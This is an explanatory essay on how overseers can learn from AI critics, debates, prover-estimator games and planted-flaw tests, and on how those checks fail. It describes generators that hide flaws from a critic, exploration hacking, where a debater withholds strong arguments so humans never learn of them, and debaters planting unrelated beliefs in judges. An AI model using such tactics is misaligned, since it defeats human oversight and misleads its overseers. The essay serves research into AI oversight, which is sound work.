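An answer key shows whether a solution's final answer is correct, but not which step went wrong. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a "self-play critic" to judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Its opponent, a "sneaky generator", changes a correct step from another model's solution into a wrong one.

To check that the altered step was really wrong, the model that wrote the solution finished the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair was kept only if the model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The critic then judged the altered step. If it found the error, it earned 1 and the generator lost 1. If it missed the error, the rewards were reversed. The generator also scored poorly if its altered step failed the check.

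In the full method, the share of the generator's altered steps that derailed the solver rose from 21.5% to 33.6%. When the researchers left failed alterations out of the generator's training, the share was only 12.1%. Whether a step derails the solver is an imperfect test of error, because it excludes mistakes that the solver can recover from, and a step could mislead one solver without being false.

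Both players began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on steps that people had labelled. The researchers measured the critic on ProcessBench, a collection of human-checked solutions, using equal numbers of right and wrong steps. Its average accuracy was 70.8% before the game, 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two.

On DeltaBench, which contains much longer chains of reasoning, average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, even though the share of errors that the critic caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The average rose only because the critic's false-alarm rate fell from 54.1% to 31.8%.

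The second round worked only after the generator switched opponents. The updated generator first played the critic from round 1 and won 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered that critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same generator then played the original critic and won 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on these games together with the earlier ones gave the 77.7% result.

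Chen and colleagues compare the critic's training to people learning chess from opponents at their own level. A likely reason is that half of the critic's training examples are its own wrong verdicts. When it rarely loses, those examples come from a narrow set of cases, and the critic may overfit to them. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a critic can stop learning from an opponent well before it can catch most errors.

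### When the reward depends on someone else's revision

A known right answer isn't enough to make a critic accurate if the critic's reward depends on something else. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a critic with a cooperative partner instead of an opponent. A fixed model, the actor, answers a mathematics problem, the critic comments on the answer, and the actor revises it.

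The critic was first trained with indirect rewards, which made it better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other. When it was rewarded for a correct revised answer, it became too cautious and left many errors alone. When the reward for repairing a wrong answer was five times the reward for preserving a right one, it encouraged changes too readily.

An indirect reward can favour an inaccurate verdict. Suppose that when the critic objects, the actor repairs 5% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. If an answer has a 60% chance of being wrong, an objection produces a repair 3% of the time and spoils a right answer 4% of the time, so the critic earns more by approving the answer even though it is probably wrong.

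Xi and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the critic directly for judging the original answer correctly. In a second stage, they kept this direct reward, added the reward for a good revision, and penalized the critic for drifting from its first-stage version. The table shows results on a standard set of competition problems, with Qwen2.5-3B in both roles. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that use indirect rewards.

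| Critic | Correct verdicts | Actor's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% |
| Trained on example critiques only | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Retroformer | 65.1% | 44.5% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Critique-RL | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The indirect methods changed verdict accuracy by less than three percentage points, while the direct reward raised it by more than 16. The actor's results improved much less, so an overseer who saw only the revised answers would have noticed little difference between these critics. Removing the direct reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered verdict accuracy to 77.7%.

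### Why these critics stayed informative

All the successful critics here learned by being rewarded directly for matching a label that neither player could change, such as an answer key or the solver's success rate. The need for such a label is also the method's main limit. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where correct answers are too difficult or expensive to obtain.

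A label is useful only if the training data contain both right and wrong answers. As an honest generator improves, it makes fewer mistakes for its critic to learn from. Sneaky players solve this problem because they are rewarded for being wrong, so they keep supplying errors however good the helpful player becomes. But they supply only the kinds of errors a sneaky model finds, and an honest model's mistakes may be different.

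The language-model experiments also stopped long before either player had run out of ways to improve. In theory, a verifier that commits to a perfect checking rule stays informative at equilibrium. But these verifiers had no such rule, and training the prover for longer could make a frozen verifier useless. In one of Kirchner and colleagues' variations, the prover's reward depended only on the verifier's score, and the researchers ended each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. By then, an answer could score highly and still be almost certainly wrong. The score is therefore evidence of correctness only for a model that hasn't trained against that verifier long enough to find its weaknesses.

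## What a human overseer can infer when the critic finds nothing

Many critics report flaws instead of giving scores, and an overseer has to interpret the cases where they report none. How much the overseer can infer from those cases depends on the critic's power, meaning how often it catches real flaws.

### Silence and Bayes' rule

Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs are flawed and the critic has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are sound, and the critic passes 855 of them. The critic's power, the probability that it flags a flawed output, determines how many of the 100 flawed outputs it passes.

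| Critic's power | Flawed outputs it passes | Chance that an unflagged output is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 10% |

If π is the share of flawed outputs, w the power and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(flaw | silence) = π(1 − w) / [π(1 − w) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

If the critic's power is 5%, it flags flawed and sound outputs equally often, so an output has a 10% chance of being flawed whether or not the critic flags it.

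An overseer can't tell which row of the table applies by counting flags. The critic flags a share πw + (1 − π)f of all outputs. With f = 5%, that share is 5% both when the generator makes no mistakes, whatever the critic's power, and when the critic's power is 5%, however many mistakes the generator makes.

### How training removes the flaws a critic can catch

Now suppose the generator trains to avoid flags. By the indifference condition, the critic at equilibrium is equally likely to flag every output the generator still produces. If some of those outputs are flawed and some are sound, the critic flags both kinds at the same rate, so its power on the remaining flaws equals its false-alarm rate.

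This is the same as the one-half result, with flawed and sound outputs in place of generated and real ones. A verdict that is equally likely in both cases gives the overseer no reason to revise the starting proportion, which is one half in a GAN and 10% here.

The argument assumes that the generator is rewarded only for avoiding flags and can move probability freely between outputs, so it doesn't apply to a prover-verifier game with a sound verifier.

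The generator can remove catchable flaws by fixing them or by replacing them with flaws the critic misses. Suppose that, before training, 8% of outputs have a flaw the critic catches 95% of the time, and 2% have a flaw it catches 5% of the time.

| | Before training | Catchable flaws fixed | Catchable flaws replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a catchable flaw | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Outputs with a flaw the critic misses | 2% | 2% | 10% |
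| Outputs the critic flags | 12.2% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that an unflagged output is flawed | 2.6% | 2% | 10% |

In both cases the flag rate falls from 12.2% to 5%, so an overseer who watched only that rate would see the same improvement. The critic's overall power was 77% before training. If the overseer still relied on that figure after the generator had replaced its flaws, they would estimate a 2.6% chance of a flaw in an unflagged output, when the actual chance was 10%.

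The overseer can't update its estimate of the critic's catch rate by watching the critic work, because the flaws it could catch no longer appear. The critic might still catch 95% of them if they came back, or it might have lost the ability. Running the current critic on flawed outputs saved from early in training would show which is true, but it wouldn't measure how well the critic detects the flaws that remain.

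### What an interested speaker can convey

The generator and critic have opposing objectives, but the overseer is a third party. What the overseer can learn from either model depends on how that model's objective relates to the overseer's. Economists study this problem with cheap-talk games, in which an informed sender sends a message that has no direct effect on payoffs and that the receiver can't check.

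In a zero-sum game, the sender's message is worthless to the receiver. The receiver can do at least as well as with no message by ignoring it, and the sender can prevent the receiver from doing any better by sending the same message whatever the facts are. Wolitzky (2024) adds, in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, that messages are also uninformative when the sender always wants the receiver to choose yes over no. A generator rewarded only for approval has the same incentive, so its assurance that an output is sound carries no information.

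*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when interests partly agree, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. Suppose the severity of a flaw is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the sender always wants the receiver to act as if it were 0.1 higher than it is. The most informative report the receiver can get is whether the severity is below or above 0.3. The receiver then acts as if it were 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the severity is exactly 0.3, the sender wants the receiver to act as if it were 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so the sender has no reason to misreport on either side of 0.3. If the sender wants the receiver to overestimate the severity by 0.25 or more, no informative report is possible.

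A sender who only wants approval can sometimes still make a useful comparison. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, a buyer will buy at most one, and the seller doesn't care which. If the seller reports which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A generator might also rank two of its outputs honestly, even though its claims about either one alone carry no information. But the seller in the example is indifferent between the two reports, and Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria would hold if the seller slightly preferred to sell one of the goods.

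### What two rivals can convey

Two informed rivals can inform an overseer better than a single speaker with a stake in the decision, especially if they can prove what they say. When the decision depends on evidence that anyone can verify, each fact that would change the decision helps one of the rivals, who then has a reason to produce it. If both stay silent, that is good evidence that neither has such a fact left to produce.

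Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a well-informed and suitably sceptical decision-maker may not need competition between interested parties, because they know what evidence to expect and can treat its absence as a bad sign. For someone less informed or less sceptical, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An overseer of a very capable model is likely to need that help, so it matters whether the model and its critic have opposed interests and whether both can find the relevant evidence.

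Rivals can also inform a third party when nobody can check their claims, but under narrower conditions. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that full revelation is possible if the uncertain facts have at least two dimensions, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose a program has a speed and a level of security. One adviser wants the overseer to overrate its speed, and the other its security. The overseer can ask the first adviser only about security and the second only about speed, because neither gains by lying about the quality they have no stake in.

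Battaglini's result requires the two advisers' biases to lie along different lines. Two directly opposed advisers, one who wants the overseer to overrate the program's speed and one who wants the overseer to underrate it, don't meet this condition because both are biased only about speed. Most adversarial training sets up this kind of direct opposition, so it can't rely on the result and needs claims that someone can check.

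The result also assumes that the range of possible facts has no limits. Wolitzky describes later work by Ambrus and Takahashi showing that the result fails if the facts lie within a smooth, bounded region such as a disc, because one adviser's report then restricts what the other can plausibly say.

Less ideal settings usually give partial information. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's idea in the laboratory with two senders and two yes-or-no facts, and found that receivers got more information from two senders. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, studied two fully informed rivals who face larger penalties for bigger lies. Once he ruled out implausible receiver beliefs, the receiver learned only part of the truth. Adding senders may not solve this, since in the model of *Communication with Multiple Senders*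 (2025), the receiver can't fully learn the truth from any number of them.

### What a judge learns from a debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using two opposed models to inform a human judge. Both models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which one gave more true and useful information, and each model is trained to win. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, but they stress that the assumption has to be tested for each kind of task.

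A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose a debater, Alice, gives a count of the primes among the first million or so whole numbers, along with a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the opponent, Bob, picks it. Alice then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number that the judge can check. The judge has seen only a tiny part of the full argument, but if Bob chose well at each step, that part contains an error if the total is wrong.

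If Alice wins, the judge has evidence that Bob couldn't find an error, but how strongly this supports Alice's total depends on how good Bob is at finding errors. If Bob always picked a half that contained an error, he would expose any false total. If there were a single error and Bob picked halves at random, he would reach it about once in a million debates. The judge could see the same transcript in both cases.

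An overseer can learn from who wins a debate if truthful debaters win more often. If two answers are equally likely beforehand and the truthful side wins 80% of the time, the winning answer has an 80% chance of being right. But at the equilibrium that Irving and colleagues hope for, both debaters may give the same answer, in which case the overseer learns nothing about whether it is right from the judge's choice between them. They even suggest that the debate is unnecessary after training. An overseer who took the answer without a debate would be relying entirely on the belief that training had made every other answer lose.

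Irving and colleagues' first experiment used handwritten digits. Two agents revealed pixels to a classifier that could see only a few of them, each trying to make it choose a different digit. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to show but couldn't falsify them, so the evidence was verifiable, which is the more favourable case for a judge.

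A transcript can also convey information unrelated to the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them for other reasons. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts each of its probability estimates by an amount too small to lose the debate. The information this leaks about an unrelated hypothesis grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds. A judge could therefore reach the correct verdict and still adopt a belief the debater chose to plant. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist across rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

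### When conceding is the best move

Sometimes the rules make silence the expected result. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the theory of debate, proposes a scoring system in which a debater gets 1 point for an objection that convinces the judge, then loses 2 if the other side refutes it. A debater who concedes loses no further points, so one with only a bad objection does better to concede if the chance of refutation is above one half.

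At the honest equilibrium of this game, the second debater concedes at once because there is nothing wrong with the first answer. But *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* notes that a debater who expects convincing lies in reply would also concede early, to avoid losing 2 points again and again. The overseer sees the same immediate concession in both cases. Early concessions also give the models little practice at refuting dishonest objections, so the critic could become weaker while it is silent. The essay's author later admitted that the argument for preferring this scoring over ordinary zero-sum scoring was weak, but concessions are hard to interpret whether or not that argument holds.

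### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even a perfectly motivated opponent may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to show where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both her and her opponent, Bob, that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which.

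If Bob has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly in each round, his chance of following the error through five rounds is one in 100,000. He fails almost as often when Alice is lying as when she is telling the truth, so by Bayes' rule his failure is almost no evidence of whether she is lying. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments with human debaters as well as in theory.

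Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to let Bob express doubt without locating the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the prover answers the question and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is right. The debate then repeats these steps:

1. The prover states whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
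3. The prover gains if the new probabilities show that the old one was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they show the opposite.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate moves on to that.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into four ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor, and each subclaim says that one range contains none. An estimator that can't distinguish the ranges gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true, and gives all four together no chance. If the prover picks a range at random and bets that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so it averages zero. The prover can profit on average only if it has information about the ranges that the estimator lacks.

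The overseer can now get the information that Bob's failure didn't provide. The estimator assigns a probability close to zero that the number is prime, even though it can't identify a factor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that the estimator can achieve outcome indistinguishability with the prover as the test, meaning that on average over many questions, the prover can't distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth. These probabilities may still be inaccurate on individual questions.

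The method also rejects some correct arguments. It requires an argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Reversing the majority would take flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so if each favourable study has a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4ε chance of being wrong. They write this limit as ρ = 4. A long proof in which every step is essential is much less stable, and the prover may lose with it even if it is valid. A low probability from the estimator therefore doesn't show that the claim is false. (The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.)

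If the conditions hold, the prover is right more than 1 − 5ε of the time at any approximate equilibrium in which it commits first and the estimator responds. The conditions are demanding. The prover must know the answers to all its subclaims, and its arguments must be stable. Each condition can fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of rounds. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is about 4 questions in 100,000.

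Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can use the prover's average payoff to check whether training has worked. A prover with stable arguments that it understands can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against a good enough estimator, a prover that is right only 90% of the time can earn at most 90% of that, plus a small error term. In the same example, the two payoffs would differ by about 0.0004 on a scale from −1 to 1, so detecting the difference could take very many debates. The comparison also fails if the estimator is weak, because a dishonest prover can then earn a high payoff too. So far the support for the method is theoretical, and nobody knows how close ordinary training would come to the equilibrium the theorems describe.

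### Arguing that training reached equilibrium

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on such a system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their hypothetical system is an AI researcher that works in a sealed datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper. The developer has to defend four claims:

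- training reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game;
- at such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers at most a small share of the time;
- continued training keeps that share small after deployment;
- the system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The equilibrium has to be global because a debater's reward can level off while better strategies remain untried. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep humans from learning of it. The overseer would see rewards level off and the opponent raise no objection, just as at a real equilibrium.

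One test Buhl and colleagues suggest is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the estimator hadn't been missing much. This is the exploitability test again, and it has the same weakness: the newly trained estimator might avoid the same arguments as the old one. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees about exploration, and that nobody can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

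Another proposal is to debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of missing a false claim, all ten out of ten debates would miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if the debaters miss it because of a blind spot they share, the later debates add no information to the first. The overseer would need to know why debates fail before multiplying the probabilities.

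### Keeping the predictor and discarding the adversary

Another proposal, *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), trains a predictor and an adversary on questions put to a human. The adversary should eventually fall silent, and it isn't used after training. The predictor estimates what the human will believe at the end of the exchange. The adversary then gives the human an argument, and gets more reward the further the argument moves the predictor's estimate. They repeat this until the estimate stops changing.

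Suppose the predictor predicts that the human will end up 70% sure of a claim, and the adversary has an argument that would reduce this to 40%. The adversary gets a reward of 0.3 the first time it uses the argument. Training then moves the prediction to 40%, and the same argument earns nothing. If training succeeds, no available argument can move the prediction, and the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. Although the adversary can no longer find a useful argument, the predictor still provides an estimate of what the human would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

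That estimate is about the human's beliefs, which may be wrong. It could also be stable and false if the human accepts the predictor's own answers as premises. In a comment on Hubinger's post, one reader imagined a predictor that answers 8 to "2 + 5" and 2 to "8 − 5". Each error supports the other, and if the sums were long enough, the human couldn't tell that either answer was wrong. Hubinger's defence requires arguments to always lead back to simpler questions, and the commenter doubted that this was possible outside arithmetic.

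The commenter also objected that the adversary earns nothing at the intended equilibrium, so it might do better by withholding information at random. Suppose a coin landed heads, both models can see it, and the human gives heads a 50% chance until the adversary reveals the result. If the adversary always reveals it, the predictor's initial estimate of the human's final belief is 100%, and the adversary earns zero. If the adversary reveals it half the time, the predictor's best initial estimate is 75%. Either revealing or withholding the result then moves the estimate by 25 points.

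Hubinger replied that the adversary must be myopic, meaning it should choose the best argument for the current step and treat the predictor as fixed. An adversary that withholds information to keep the predictor uncertain accounts for how its habits shape the predictor, which a myopic one wouldn't do. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this myopia. Hubinger suggested extra checks to enforce it but acknowledged that nobody knew whether they would work.

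In the coin example, myopia helps only if there are several rounds. If the predictor were certain that the adversary would reveal the coin in the last round, even a myopic adversary would gain by staying silent, because the human would remain at 50%. So the adversary randomises, and with one round the predictor starts at 75%. It starts at 87.5% with two rounds and about 98% with five, so adding rounds brings it close to the truth but never all the way.

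Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version in *From Competition to Coordination*, prompting existing language models to play the two roles without training either. On a test of common misconceptions, average accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points for GPT models and 6.1 for Qwen models. On a test of judgements about justice, it fell by 1.0 point for GPT models and rose by 10.0 for Qwen. They ended each exchange after ten judgements or when the last three estimates were within 0.2 of one another. An estimate could still be rising from 45% to 60% at that point, so these results don't show what happens once the adversary has nothing left to say.

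### Checks with a known chance of finding a flaw

An overseer doesn't need to estimate how likely a critic is to catch a false claim if the check has a known chance of exposing one, whatever the model says in reply. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) argues that a passed check should count as evidence only if it meets this condition.

Suppose a model gives a table C as the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. The overseer can pick a random list r of zeros and ones, multiply B by r and then A by the result, and compare this with C times r. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong table has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests with fresh lists. If 10% of such products are wrong, the chance that one is wrong after passing all five tests is at most about 0.35%. Training can't teach the model to evade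 the test, because the overseer picks r after the model has produced C.

For most tasks, no such test exists. A conference schedule with one conflict among 1,000 requirements would pass a single random check 99.9% of the time. People also make mistakes when checking, and Zhang and colleagues include a bound on those mistakes in their calculation. They also ran simulations in which one language model, the verifier, questioned another. When they told the other model to defend a wrong answer, the verifier rejected most of its arguments. But the answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest only for some pairs of models, and the simulations included no people.

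### Measuring power with planted flaws

When no test has a guaranteed power, an overseer can estimate the critic's power by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. Catchable flaws disappear at equilibrium, so the overseer has to supply them. If the critic finds 90 of 100 planted flaws, its estimated power on flaws of that kind is 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The overseer also needs sound outputs prepared in the same way, to measure how often the critic raises false alarms.

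Developers also use planted flaws to train critics. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The team used these examples to train CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. This is encouraging evidence that skill at finding planted bugs carries over to real ones, though preference doesn't measure how many bugs the critic misses.

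Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Real weapons are so rare that a screener could work for a long time without seeing one, and without these tests managers would have almost nothing to measure.

People also miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test with many planted flaws can therefore overestimate how well a human reviewer will do when flaws are rare. If 1% of outputs are flawed and there are no false alarms, a passed output has a 0.07% chance of being flawed at a 7% miss rate, and a 0.3% chance at a 30% miss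 rate. A frozen model that judges each output separately doesn't have this problem, but a critic that is still training might, because how often it meets flaws also affects its training.

Planted flaws may be easier for a critic to catch than real ones. People plant the mistakes they can think of, which the critic has probably already learned to look for. Inserting a flaw can also leave traces, such as a change of style in the middle of a program, so the critic may detect the edit without understanding the mistake. Most importantly, opposed training selects the generator's remaining flaws for being hard to catch, while planted flaws have not gone through that selection.

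In the earlier example, a tester who planted only catchable flaws would measure the critic's power as 95%. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw in an unflagged output would then appear to be about 0.6%. If the generator had replaced its catchable flaws with ones the critic misses, the true chance would be 10%.

A tester can narrow this gap by planting flaws that a new generator finds when it trains against the frozen critic. These are closer to the flaws that remain after opposed training, although the original generator may have found different ones. To learn about the original generator's flaws, someone has to review a random sample of its outputs. If the reviewer found 20 flawed outputs and the critic had flagged only one of them, the absence of a flag would be very weak evidence that an output was sound, however many planted flaws the critic had caught.
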